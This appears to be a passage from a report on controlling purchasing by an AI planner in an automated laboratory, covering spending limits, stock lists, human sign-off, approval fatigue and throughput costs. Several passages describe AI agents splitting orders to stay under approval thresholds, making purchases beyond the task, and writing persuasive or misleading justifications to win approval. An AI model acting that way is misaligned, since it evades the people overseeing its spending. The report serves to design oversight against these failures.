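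The agency in charge of the cards objected that the auditors had counted some appropriate purchases as failures, and that not every purchase needs both checks. The objection is fair where fraud is the concern, since a missing signature does not make a purchase improper. But in an AI-run laboratory, the receipt may be the only evidence of what was delivered.

A spending limit does little to stop small purchases of the wrong thing. In one case, a postmaster used a government card to pay for two internet dating services over 15 months. These were the only charges on the monthly statements, and the Postal Service authorised and paid every one. The postmaster later repaid just over $1,100. A reviewer comparing the charges with a list of permitted purchases would have found the problem in the first month.

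A follow-up, GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), tested a random sample of 300 small purchases from the 2014 financial year. It found incomplete approval records for 22% of them but little evidence of fraud. The Department of the Interior had given its cardholders blanket authority for most small purchases and argued that documenting prior approval would cost more than it saved. The auditors suggested "broad, but not unlimited, preauthorizations" as a compromise, and a stock list is one example.

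More recent audits have found some of the same problems. At the National Archives, 11 of the 49 purchases that auditors tested from the 2024 financial year lacked adequate evidence of receipt. The auditors deliberately chose high-risk purchases, so the proportion is a poor guide to the rest. In one case, an employee had saved a colleague's card details in a personal account on a shopping website. The purchase appeared legitimate, but an AI agent working in that employee's browser could have used the card too.

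The same audit found that a cardholder with a $5,000 limit had made two payments to one company, of $3,209.77 and $2,584.94, a minute apart for a single truck shipment. The newest audit, the Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026), also found several purchases that cardholders had split to get around the limit. By contrast, SSA OIG (2026), the inspector general's office for the US Social Security Administration, reported in April 2026 that it had found nothing in the agency's card purchases that needed further audit.

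An AI planner might split orders without aiming to evade a rule. If the purchasing system rejects an $800 order because the limit is $500, the planner might place two $400 orders just to finish its task. Splitting an order for a listed solvent gets around the spending limit but not the inventory limit. If the laboratory relies on a price threshold to send orders for new materials to a person, splitting such an order avoids that review and gets around both limits.

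### AI agents with money to spend

Several companies have given AI agents real money and let them run businesses. None of these agents planned experiments, but their mistakes show which kinds of damage a budget can limit and which it can't.

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed inventory and set prices for a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison reports in *Project Vend* that the model's instructions warned it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and told it not to order much more than the vending machine could hold. The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded the model to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

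The second phase used newer models and changed several things at once. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and research suppliers in a web browser. It still had no way to pay, so it always had to check with a person before buying. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes to be a set procedure for new product requests, in which Claudius checked prices and delivery times before quoting them. The report does not separate the effects of the changes, and the new models may account for some of the improvement.

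A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, which supports the earlier warning about using a second agent to check the first.

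Both agents were also ready to agree to a contract fixing the future price of 400 pounds of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. The problem was the type of transaction, and at $260 the contract would have passed almost any spending limit.

#### Trials in 2026

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shop, has since run larger trials. In April 2026, it gave an agent based on Google's Gemini a $21,000 budget to run a café in Stockholm. The agent found suppliers, placed orders and hired staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the agent had spent more than $16,000 and brought in $5,700 in sales. Some of the money went on setting up the café, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of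 Andon Labs' staff suggested that the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its working memory.

Buying the gloves and buying the tomatoes were different kinds of mistake. A café needs gloves, so a cap on quantity would have prevented most of that waste. Preventing the tomato purchase would have required a list of ingredients to check the order against. The budget limited how much the café could lose, but it allowed both purchases.

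Andon Labs also gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, where it signed a lease and negotiated with suppliers, according to *World's first AI store manager*. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). An agent that can fail to apply its own rules could also fail to apply a spending limit, which is another reason to enforce limits in separate software.

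The newest trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026. Three leading models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five online businesses without human help. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. All 15 lost money over the 77-hour trial. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. One business, which sold printed funeral programmes, lost $503. The starting capital kept the possible losses small, as a money limit is meant to, but it did not determine what the agents bought.

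### Combining a money limit with a stock list

The two limits protect different things, so an order should pass both. The laboratory can place an order automatically if every item is on the stock list and within its maximum quantity, and the cost is within the spending limits. An order that fails either test goes to a person with authority over that test.

| | Within the spending limits | Over a spending limit |
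|---|---|---|
| Listed materials, within maximum quantities | Software places the order | A budget-holder decides |
| Any new material | Sign-off for the material | Sign-off for the material, and a budget-holder's approval |

Approval to use a material should be separate from approval to spend money on it. A chemist who approves a new reagent has not agreed to pay any price for it, and a new material needs sign-off even if it is free.

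The laboratory can set the monthly limit much as it sets a reorder point, by adding a margin to the average. If it spends an average of $4,000 a month on listed materials, with a standard deviation of $600, a limit of $4,000 + 1.645 × $600 ≈ $5,000 would interrupt legitimate orders in about one month in 20, again assuming a normal distribution. The limit can be fairly generous because the stock list already restricts what can be bought. Unspent money should not carry over, or a few quiet months would leave the planner with a large allowance.

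#### Signs that a limit is failing

A cluster of orders just below a threshold is the classic sign that a planner is avoiding approval. If orders over $500 need approval, a reviewer can compare the number between $450 and $500 with the number between $500 and $550. If there are 14 in the lower range and two in the upper, and each order was equally likely to fall in either range, the chance of 14 or more falling in the lower range would be about 1 in 480. The cluster may still have an innocent cause, because suppliers often set prices such as $499. Comparing these orders with those placed before the threshold existed would help to rule that out.

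To find purchases split into smaller orders to stay under a spending threshold, GAO searched for several purchases by the same cardholder from the same seller on the same day. Purchasing software can catch these before the money is spent by applying the threshold to the day's combined orders. A planner could also spread a purchase over a week or several suppliers, so the software should compare each project's total spending with its usual rate.

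Some signs point to a problem with the stock list instead. If an unlisted product number appears in the payment records without a sign-off, the separation has failed, even if the item cost two dollars. Growth in the number of different products ordered each month also deserves attention, because a planner can buy a wider range of materials without spending more.

A limit can also be too tight. The laboratory should look for signs of this, such as researchers stockpiling reagents, lending each other cards or paying for supplies themselves. They usually do this to keep experiments running, but their purchases bypass the spending limit and may also bypass the stock list.

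## Human approval of new materials

A laboratory that never adds to its stock list will eventually block useful work, so most laboratories need a way to add new materials. How much the inventory bound rules out then depends on which requests people refuse.

### From request to decision

Suppose a planner wants benzyl alcohol to make the perfume ingredient benzyl acetate. It first files a request with fixed fields. People and other software then add the information that the planner should not supply.

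| Field | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Benzyl alcohol, CAS number 100-51-6, and one product number | Planner |
| Quantity | 100 mL | Planner |
| Purpose | Make benzyl acetate in one numbered experiment | Planner |
| Listed alternatives tried | Ethanol and butan-1-ol, with experiment numbers | Planner |
| Composition and hazards | The supplier's data sheet | Purchasing software |
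| Earlier requests for this material | None | Purchasing software |
| Legal and site restrictions | None found | Safety officer |
| Effect on the reachable set | New esters, an aldehyde and an acid | A chemist from outside the project |
| Decision | 100 mL, order within 30 days, remove after 90 | Approver |

A CAS number identifies a substance under any of its names. HU Berlin's *Using quartzy new*, a research group's purchasing instructions, requires one for specific chemicals and forbids generic names. The field for alternatives should contain experiment numbers so that software can retrieve the results and show whether the planner ran those experiments.

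The safety officer then checks whether the laboratory may lawfully hold the material and whether the building can store it. This check comes early because a material that fails it needs no further work.

Next, someone estimates what the material would add to the reachable set. If S is the current stock and x is the new material, the addition is everything in R(S ∪ {x}, O) that is not in R(S, O). Nobody can calculate this exactly, because chemists do not know every possible reaction. Software can approximate it by applying known types of reaction to the new material and everything in stock, adding the products to the set, and repeating two or three times. A chemist then checks the result for implausible or missing products. For benzyl alcohol, the first round gives its esters with the acids in stock. If the laboratory also has potassium permanganate, the first round also gives benzaldehyde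 and benzoic acid, and the second gives the esters of benzoic acid.

If acetic acid is already in stock, buying finished benzyl acetate adds exactly the same substances to the reachable set as buying benzyl alcohol. The laboratory can split benzyl acetate into benzyl alcohol and acetic acid, just as it can split ethyl acetate. An approver can therefore use this estimate to see that buying the finished product is no more restrictive than buying the new starting material, even though it seems narrower.

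The estimate should also state what remains unknown. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks AI agents' actions and labels each one "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The paper suggests sending unknowns to a person with a statement of the missing evidence. A chemist who cannot predict how a new enzyme will act on the rest of the stock should likewise write "unknown" rather than "no effect".

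A named person then approves the request, refuses it, or approves a smaller amount. Each approval covers one product number, one quantity and one purpose, and sets deadlines for placing the order and for removing any remaining material from the laboratory.

The stated purpose limits the planner only if software enforces it. If the system that authorises experiments lets the planner use benzyl alcohol only in the named experiment, the approval adds much less than the estimate suggests. Otherwise, the approver should assume that the planner could use the material in any way the equipment allows.

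### Reorders and new items in existing software

Much laboratory software already has separate routes for reordering an item and requesting a new one. In the MIT group's software, Quartzy, reorders start from the laboratory's own inventory (Quartzy, *Request items from the Inventory*). Requests for anything else start from a much larger catalogue of suppliers' products (Quartzy, *Add a request to your Lab*). A laboratory could let its planner reorder items and allow only people to request new ones.

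LabArchives has a Reorder option for existing items and a separate request form for new ones, but this distinction is made for convenience and can fail. The reorder form comes partly filled in, but the user can edit the catalogue number, so a reorder of butan-1-ol could become a first order for pentan-1-ol. Both forms have the same required fields, which don't include the purpose of the order. The laboratory manager sees the same options, to approve or cancel, in both cases.

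In the purchasing system described in UW Genome Sciences' *Genome Sciences Purchase Path Training Guide* (2023), a "Unit Purchasing Requester" can prepare an order but cannot submit it. That limit suits a planner, but the role can also update the product database and record deliveries, both of which a planner must not do. The system also adds items to the database automatically as users order them, so a material bought once becomes available for reordering even if the approver meant to allow only one purchase. The stock list therefore has to be separate from the list of past purchases.

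In the same system, the form for radioactive materials requires the name of an investigator whom the university's radiation safety office has on file as authorised to use them, and standing orders have start and end dates. A laboratory could adopt both features for new materials by requiring a named approver and an end date for each one.

### Who should approve

The project scientist knows whether the experiment needs benzyl alcohol or could use a listed alcohol instead, but wants the experiment to succeed and may know little about what other projects keep in stock. A safety officer can judge hazards, storage and legal restrictions, but may not be able to tell whether the proposed chemistry makes sense or what else it would allow. Purchasing staff can check the supplier, product number and price, and can spot duplicate requests, but the laboratory should not expect them to know that an oxidant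 turns alcohols into acids.

The final decision should go to a chemist or biochemist from outside the project, who can understand the estimate of the reachable set and has less to gain from a quick approval. The project scientist should confirm the need first, and the safety officer should be able to refuse. Each should sign a specific statement, such as "no listed alcohol will work for this experiment". If all three just click "approve", each may assume another has checked the difficult part.

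HU Berlin's group uses a simpler sequence, in which a supervisor approves each request before the laboratory manager considers it. This helps prevent unnecessary purchases, but if both people work on the same project, neither is an independent judge of what the material would add.

### Named ordering authority in US law

US law already requires named people to authorise orders or transfers of some materials. These materials are far more sensitive than benzyl alcohol, but a laboratory can use several features of the rules without copying their paperwork.

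The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers organisations that handle controlled substances. An order for substances in Schedules I and II, the two most tightly regulated groups, is valid only on behalf of the registered person or organisation named on it, and only while the registration for those substances is in force (FindLaw's *Persons entitled to order Schedule I and II controlled substances*). An organisation can authorise an employee to sign orders by granting a power of attorney. If the organisation is a corporation, this document needs the signatures of an officer, the employee and two witnesses (FindLaw's *Power of attorney*).

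The rules on who can grant this power have become stricter. According to Houck (2026), in *DEA Fine Tunes Power of Attorney and DEA-222 Requirements*, whoever had signed the latest registration application could once grant it. DEA's *New Single-Sheet Format for U.S. Official Order Form* (2019) limited granting to the registrant, a partner or an officer, and a March 2026 amendment applied the same limit to revoking the power. The DEA said it was concerned that people could abuse signing authority to divert drugs. A laboratory similarly needs to control who can appoint approvers. If a project scientist can name any colleague as an approver, the planner's requests may need approval from only the most agreeable person in the group.

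The laboratory also has to remove approvers promptly, or someone could still use a former employee's account to approve materials. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required organisations that let employees sign electronic orders for controlled substances to keep a list of those employees, and to report within six hours when one left or lost the power to sign.

Transferring certain regulated biological agents and toxins requires advance permission from one of two federal agencies. Organisations apply using the form described in the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 2*. According to the eCFR's *§ 121.16 Transfers*, permission lasts 30 days and becomes void immediately if any supporting facts change. Before transferring a toxin, the sender must also document the amount and the recipient's legitimate need for the toxin.

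A laboratory's approvals should likewise lapse when the facts behind them change. An approval for benzyl alcohol, for example, should lapse if the planner changes the experiment or the supplier changes the product. It should also lapse if the laboratory adds an oxidant to its stock before the bottle arrives, because the chemist estimated the effect of benzyl alcohol on a stock that did not include the oxidant.

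The rules for biological agents also separate scientific direction from compliance. A principal investigator directs the research (eCFR definitions), while a "Responsible Official" has the authority and control to ensure that the organisation follows the regulations (Chan Robles' *42 C.F.R. Part 73*). The project scientist and the outside approver would have a similar relationship in an AI-run laboratory.

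### How often people approve what an AI agent requests

Requiring sign-off ensures that a person makes the decision, but they may make it without much thought. The closest measurements of how people handle approval requests come from software development and everyday tasks, not reagent orders.

#### Approving one action at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern routine commands, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts.

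Anthropic was about to replace manual approval with an automated check for many users, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly. The testers also had less at stake than people working on their own projects. But the decline over a session is still a clear reason not to send approvers a long stream of small requests.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary systems, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and another that sends 500. The reviewer reads the five carefully but tires long before finishing the 500. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing agents' actions because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect pressure to get through the requests, and a laboratory should not treat it as evidence that the planner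 should have more freedom.

People reject plans much more often than permission prompts. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval. Many may do so because they prefer another approach rather than because they noticed a danger, but they evidently read the plans. A request for a new material should therefore resemble a plan more than a permission prompt. The planner could submit one carefully prepared request a week, listing everything it needs for a project, and software could handle routine reorders.

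#### Purchases outside the task

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action allowed those seven actions 40% of the time. Two of the seven were small purchases. Among these participants, 35% approved $12 of travel insurance and 32% approved a $25 airport lounge pass.

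Another group first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, including spending money. They could allow it, never allow it, or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that came back to them. Yan added some people to this group without random assignment, so the comparison between the groups needs some caution. It still suggests that choosing "ask" can postpone a decision that people will later make badly. A laboratory that already knows it does not want a class of materials should refuse them in advance.

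#### Showing the approver what the request would do

Better information can help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to review actions by an AI agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user wanted to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied raw invoice data into a file, then asked to send it to the approved auditor. Each step looked acceptable on its own, but together they broke the restriction.

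| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The gain from organising those facts is less certain, because each group had only 20 people and the estimate is compatible with no effect. Half of the requests were unsafe, which may have made the volunteers more suspicious than an approver who rarely sees an unsafe one.

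The organised display quoted the user's restriction, showed the exact file and recipient, and stated the combined effect in one place, with links to the evidence. A request for benzyl alcohol could likewise show the stock-list rule, the exact product, and a sentence such as "With the permanganate already in stock, this also makes benzoic acid and its esters available." The facts should come from the inventory and the supplier, as with Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which never relies on the agent's account of its actions.

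A single sentence may not be enough to explain a violation that depends on several linked steps. In such cases, reviewers approved seven out of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the organised display. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing these cases as a diagram or a step-by-step derivation. For a new reagent, the form could list the main routes to new products so that a chemist can check each one.

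#### Experts and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. Studies of doctors suggest that experienced chemists would not be immune. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

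Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors given AI advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those given advice without those errors.

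*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. In a laboratory, refusing a request should therefore take no more effort than approving it. If the form requires a written explanation for a refusal but only a click for an approval, a tired approver has a reason to approve.

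### Treating the planner's justification as persuasion

The planner writes its own case for each new material, and current AI systems can write very persuasively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in text conversations about British policy, AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

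The advantage seems to have come largely from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The limit also reduced checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Readers seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

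These results may not carry over to a chemist reviewing a planner's requests for materials, because the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade, and the readers were members of the public discussing politics, not specialists with data sheets. A planner whose only goal is to finish an experiment may describe its needs honestly. But developers who train a planner to complete more experiments could unintentionally reward it for requests that win approval, including misleading ones.

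Fixed fields in the purchase request are the easiest protection to add. A laboratory can limit the stated purpose to 50 words and bar attachments and follow-up messages from the planner, which keeps the planner from overwhelming the approver with claims. A short request can still be persuasive. In the experiments, the restricted AI did as well as the coached debaters, the most effective people in the study. A word limit also doesn't show whether a stated purpose such as "for cleaning glassware" is the whole truth.

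Independent lookup addresses that problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is easier than working it out alone, but can increase over-reliance in other cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes raise doctors' trust in incorrect advice. So the form should make the planner's claims easy to check rather than give the planner more room to explain them.

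*Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. An approver could first see only the material and its effect on the reachable set, and record whether the laboratory should hold it for any purpose before seeing the planner's reason. The record would then show whether the reason changed the approver's mind.

Adding a second reviewer takes the most time. Both reviewers should work from the independent evidence and record their decisions before seeing each other's. If the second reviewer reads the first one's approval before deciding, the two decisions may reflect only one judgement.

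### How often mistakes get through

Suppose an approver misses 5% of the requests that they should refuse. If the approver makes each decision independently, the chance of missing at least one in n such requests is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ.

If a human approver misses 5% of bad requests, the chance of missing at least one in 40 is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%. A 5% miss rate is optimistic, because the rate in Hossain and colleagues' study was 24% even with the best display. At 24%, the chance of missing at least one passes 50% by the third bad request.

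If two reviewers must both approve a request, and each independently misses 5% of bad ones, both will miss a given bad request 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 40 bad requests gets through falls to about 10%. As the table shows, the chance is higher if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

| Review | Bad requests missed | Chance that at least one of 40 gets through |
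|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5% | 87% |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.25% | 10% |
| The second misses a fifth of what the first misses | 1% | 33% |
| The second misses half of what the first misses | 2.5% | 64% |
| The second always makes the same mistakes | 5% | 87% |

In Anthropic's experiment, dangerous commands that were difficult for the automated check to catch also tended to be difficult for people. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People had refused only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the check blocked. Adding human review to the automated check would have lowered the overall miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

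Two human reviewers can miss the same problems because they have the same training or rely on the same incomplete data sheet. A chemist and a biochemist may be a better pair than two chemists from one group. An AI system used as the second reviewer should run on a different model from the planner, as should a purchasing agent.

A second reviewer also blocks more legitimate requests. With the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers refused 14% of legitimate requests. If two such reviewers worked independently and both had to approve, they would refuse about 26%. A laboratory could limit these refusals by using a second reviewer only when the estimated effect on the reachable set is large or the estimate includes an important unknown.

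Sending the approver fewer bad requests also reduces the risk. If automatic checks removed 30 of the 40 bad requests, and the approver still missed 5% of the rest, the chance that at least one got through would fall from 87% to 40%. The remaining ten would probably be harder to catch than average, though, so the approver's miss rate might rise.

A laboratory can estimate how often an approver misses a request that should be refused by occasionally planting one, with the purchasing system set to block the order. If the approver caught all of the first 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 5% would take 59 tests without a miss. Few laboratories will run that many, but even a few tests could reveal an approver who accepts almost everything.

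### When reasonable additions add up

Even if approvers judge every request correctly, the number of different things a laboratory can make can still grow large. Suppose a biochemistry laboratory assembles genes for coloured proteins from three parts: a promoter, which switches the gene on; a sequence that encodes the protein; and a terminator, which marks the end. With five of each part, it can make 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 different genes. If approvers accept five more of each over a year, all for good reasons, it can make 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.

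No single request looks alarming. The first adds 25 genes, a 20% increase, and the last adds 100, an increase of only 11%. An approver who looks at percentages would see the increases getting smaller as the total grew eightfold. Capping the percentage increase per request does not solve the problem, because the increases compound. If each of 40 approvals enlarged the reachable set by 10%, the set would end up about 45 times its original size.

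The same thing happens in the ester example if one approver makes a sensible decision about the alcohol and another makes one about the oxidant, each without knowing about the other chemical.

Someone therefore has to review the whole list regularly, perhaps every three months. The reviewer should estimate the reachable set for the list and compare it with a fixed baseline, such as the list on the day the rule took effect. Comparing it only with the previous quarter would allow the same gradual growth. The laboratory could set a ceiling of twice the baseline, for example, and require people to remove something before adding a material that would push the reachable set above it. A log of changes to the list would show the reviewer when each material was added and who approved it.

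The reviewer should also ask whether the laboratory would approve each material today, given everything else on the list. A reagent that was a sensible purchase in March may be unnecessary by September because its project has finished, while other materials on the list have given it many more uses.

#### What expiry dates add

With expiry dates, materials come off the approved list by default. If approvers accept four new materials a month and each approval lasts six months, the list will level off at 24 temporarily approved materials. Without expiry dates, it would grow by 48 a year.

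Renewals weaken this effect. If approvers renew a share p of approvals each time they expire, the average number of temporary materials rises towards 24/(1 − p). Renewing half gives 48 materials, and renewing 90% gives 240. People would probably click a "renew" button in an automatic reminder as readily as they click other permission prompts, so a renewal should need a new request with a fresh estimate based on the current stock.

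A later decision may also depend less on the planner's original case. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of ten months after their conversations with AI systems, the systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. An approver who was too impressed by a request in March might judge it more critically in December. Giving the renewal decision to someone who never read the original request would be better still.

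When a material's database entry expires, someone has to remove what is left of the material and confirm that it is gone, because the bottle may still be within the robot's reach after the entry is deleted. They also have to consider what the planner made from it. If the laboratory throws away its benzyl alcohol but keeps a bottle of benzyl acetate, the planner can split the ester and get the alcohol back. The reachable set shrinks only when such products are gone too, so the removal date should apply to them unless someone approves keeping them.

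## Measuring the cost in throughput

A request for a new material can delay research while a person approves it and then while a supplier delivers the material. Delivery would take just as long if the planner placed the order itself. Even without a delay, the planner may miss a discovery if a material it needed never arrives because people refuse the request, nobody sells the material, or the stock is fixed.

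Separating purchasing from planning causes the approval delay and some of the missed results, but it doesn't add to the delivery time. A laboratory that judges the separation by how long orders take to arrive will therefore overestimate how much it reduces throughput.

### A model of the delay

Suppose a planner works in rounds. In each round it designs some experiments, the machines run them, and it analyses the results. The average length of a round is

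days per round = T + p(A + D)

Here T is the experiment time, p is the share of rounds that cannot start until a new material arrives, A is the approval time and D is the delivery time.

Suppose a round takes 5 days when no new material is needed (T = 5), one round in five needs a new material (p = 0.2), and delivery takes 5 days (D = 5). If the planner could order for itself, there would be no approval delay (A = 0), and a round would take 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6 days on average. A two-day approval raises the average to 5 + 0.2 × (5 + 2) = 6.4 days, so throughput, the number of rounds per day, falls by 1 − 6/6.4, or about 6%. A ten-day approval raises the average to 8 days, and throughput falls by 25%.

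Waiting for delivery reduces throughput more than the two-day approval does. A laboratory with every material already in stock would finish a round in five days. Waiting for suppliers cuts that throughput by about 17%, before any approval delay is counted.

The share of throughput lost to approval can also be written as

A / (T/p + A + D)

where T/p is the average number of days of experiments for each new material, which is 25 in the example. A laboratory can estimate this from its records without deciding what counts as a round. The formula also puts a ceiling on the loss. However often the planner needs something new, a two-day approval cannot cost more than 2/7 of throughput, or about 29%, when deliveries take five days.

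A is the average approval time, which can be much longer than the typical approval time. An approver who answers nine requests out of ten within an hour, but leaves the tenth for 20 days while on holiday, takes about two days on average. This reduces throughput as much as taking two days over every request. Appointing a deputy would help this laboratory far more than asking the approver to answer the other nine requests faster.

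### How long approval and delivery take

Published figures on laboratory purchasing rarely separate approval from delivery, and many come from suppliers. The figures below come from researchers and journalists, and none describes an AI-run laboratory.

*Multi-site comparison of factors influencing progress of African insecticide testing facilities* comes closest to separating delays that arise inside a facility from those that arise outside it. It reports interviews at facilities working towards certification in good laboratory practice. Inside the facilities, the main causes of delay were excessive bureaucracy, slow procurement departments and late sign-off by senior managers. International shipping and customs caused further delay. One procurement officer said that a tax exemption document alone could take one to ten days. Most facilities set out to streamline their internal purchasing,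 and training made procurement staff and leadership more supportive. The interviews do not show how many days each cause added.

UC Irvine's department allows up to two weeks to process a catalogue order, including financial checks. In the example above, the full two weeks would cut throughput by about 32%.

Delivery can take much longer than five days, especially for imports. *Evaluation of the GenoScreen Deeplex Myc-TB workflow for drug-resistant tuberculosis testing* reports that sequencing kits in South Africa often took more than six weeks to arrive, which disrupted schedules. Marjorie Pizarro-Guajardo, a researcher at Universidad Andrés Bello in Chile, says in *Early career interview* that antibodies, restriction enzymes and other special reagents from Europe and the United States commonly take 60 days. If D is 60 in the example, a round takes 17 days even without approval, and a two-day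 approval lowers throughput by only about 2%. Such a laboratory would gain much more from a regional store of reagents, which the South African study recommends, than from faster approval.

Equipment takes even longer to buy. Sharma, Pandey and colleagues (2026) collected 878 responses from researchers for *Survey Report on Ease of Doing R&D in India*. Of those who answered a question about buying research equipment, 39% said it took six months to a year, and 12.6% said it took longer. These figures do not apply to reagents, but they matter when a planner needs a new instrument for a new operation. Only 38% of respondents said their institution had a central store for common consumables.

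#### Slower purchasing in US laboratories in 2025

Purchasing restrictions can delay even basic laboratory supplies. In 2025, after the US government put a one-dollar limit on its purchasing cards, Food and Drug Administration laboratories had delays in ordering basic supplies, Undark reported. Exceptions to the 30-day spending freeze needed approval from the head of the agency, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law.

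At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), job cuts affected more than 1,300 employees, including purchasing staff. In *NIH Leadership Is Failing Early Career Researchers*, published in The Scientist, an early-career researcher there describes months of bottlenecks, with some laboratories rationing gloves and paper towels. *How Trump Upended Science* (Kaiser, 2025) lists limits on purchasing among the restrictions that hampered experiments at the agency.

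None of these accounts includes the number of experiments lost, and the layoffs disrupted much more than purchasing. The shortages also involved items like gloves, which would already be on a stock list. The accounts are a reason not to send every order through a few busy people, but they are little help in estimating how much sign-off for new materials alone would reduce throughput.

### Ways to shorten the wait

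The model assumes that the laboratory stands idle until the material arrives and that the planner requests one material at a time, but neither has to be true. The table shows the average days per round in the same example under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | No approval | Two-day approval | Ten-day approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time, no other work | 6.00 | 6.40 | 8.00 |
| Other work fills three-quarters of the wait | 5.25 | 5.35 | 5.75 |
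| Three materials in each request | 5.33 | 5.47 | 6.00 |
| People have already approved 80% of what the planner asks for | 6.00 | 6.08 | 6.40 |

#### Running other work

If other experiments fill three-quarters of the waiting time, the laboratory loses only the remaining quarter, and the two-day approval reduces throughput by about 2% instead of 6%. Pizarro-Guajardo fills waiting time manually, working on side projects that partly contribute to the main goal while waiting for special reagents.

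Software can do something similar within a single project. *Search Strategies for Self-driving Laboratories with Pending Experiments* (2023) gives an example in which a laboratory keeps all its stations busy and finishes nine experiments in the time it would take to run three one after another. However, the planner has to choose each experiment before it has the results of the previous few, so it may choose less well. A planner that works around a missing reagent has the same problem, because the experiment it has to postpone may be the one whose result would help it most.

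Keeping the machines busy also does not speed up a project that is waiting for materials. If a synthesis needs four new materials, and the planner learns of each only after using the one before, the project spends 28 days waiting, including eight for approval. The laboratory's throughput could still look excellent during that time. A laboratory with a deadline should therefore measure the time to finish a project as well as the number of experiments.

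#### Batching requests

If the planner can foresee its next three needs and put them in one request, it waits a third as often. A laboratory that does this with a ten-day approval takes six days per round, the same as one whose planner buys materials one at a time without approval.

To batch its requests, a planner has to guess its future needs. It will sometimes ask for items it never uses, and each of these can enlarge the reachable set. The approver should therefore be able to approve only part of a batch.

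Holding requests for a weekly meeting delays each one by three and a half days on average if requests arrive at random. In the example, a weekly meeting followed by a two-day review lowers throughput by about 15% when the planner requests one material at a time. With three materials per request, a round takes 5.7 days, so throughput is still higher than in a laboratory that orders one material at a time without approval.

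#### Approving a wider list beforehand

People can also approve materials before the planner asks for them. If they anticipate 80% of its requests, the two-day approval lowers throughput by about 1%, and the ten-day approval by about 6%. The planner still has to wait for delivery unless the laboratory also buys the materials in advance.

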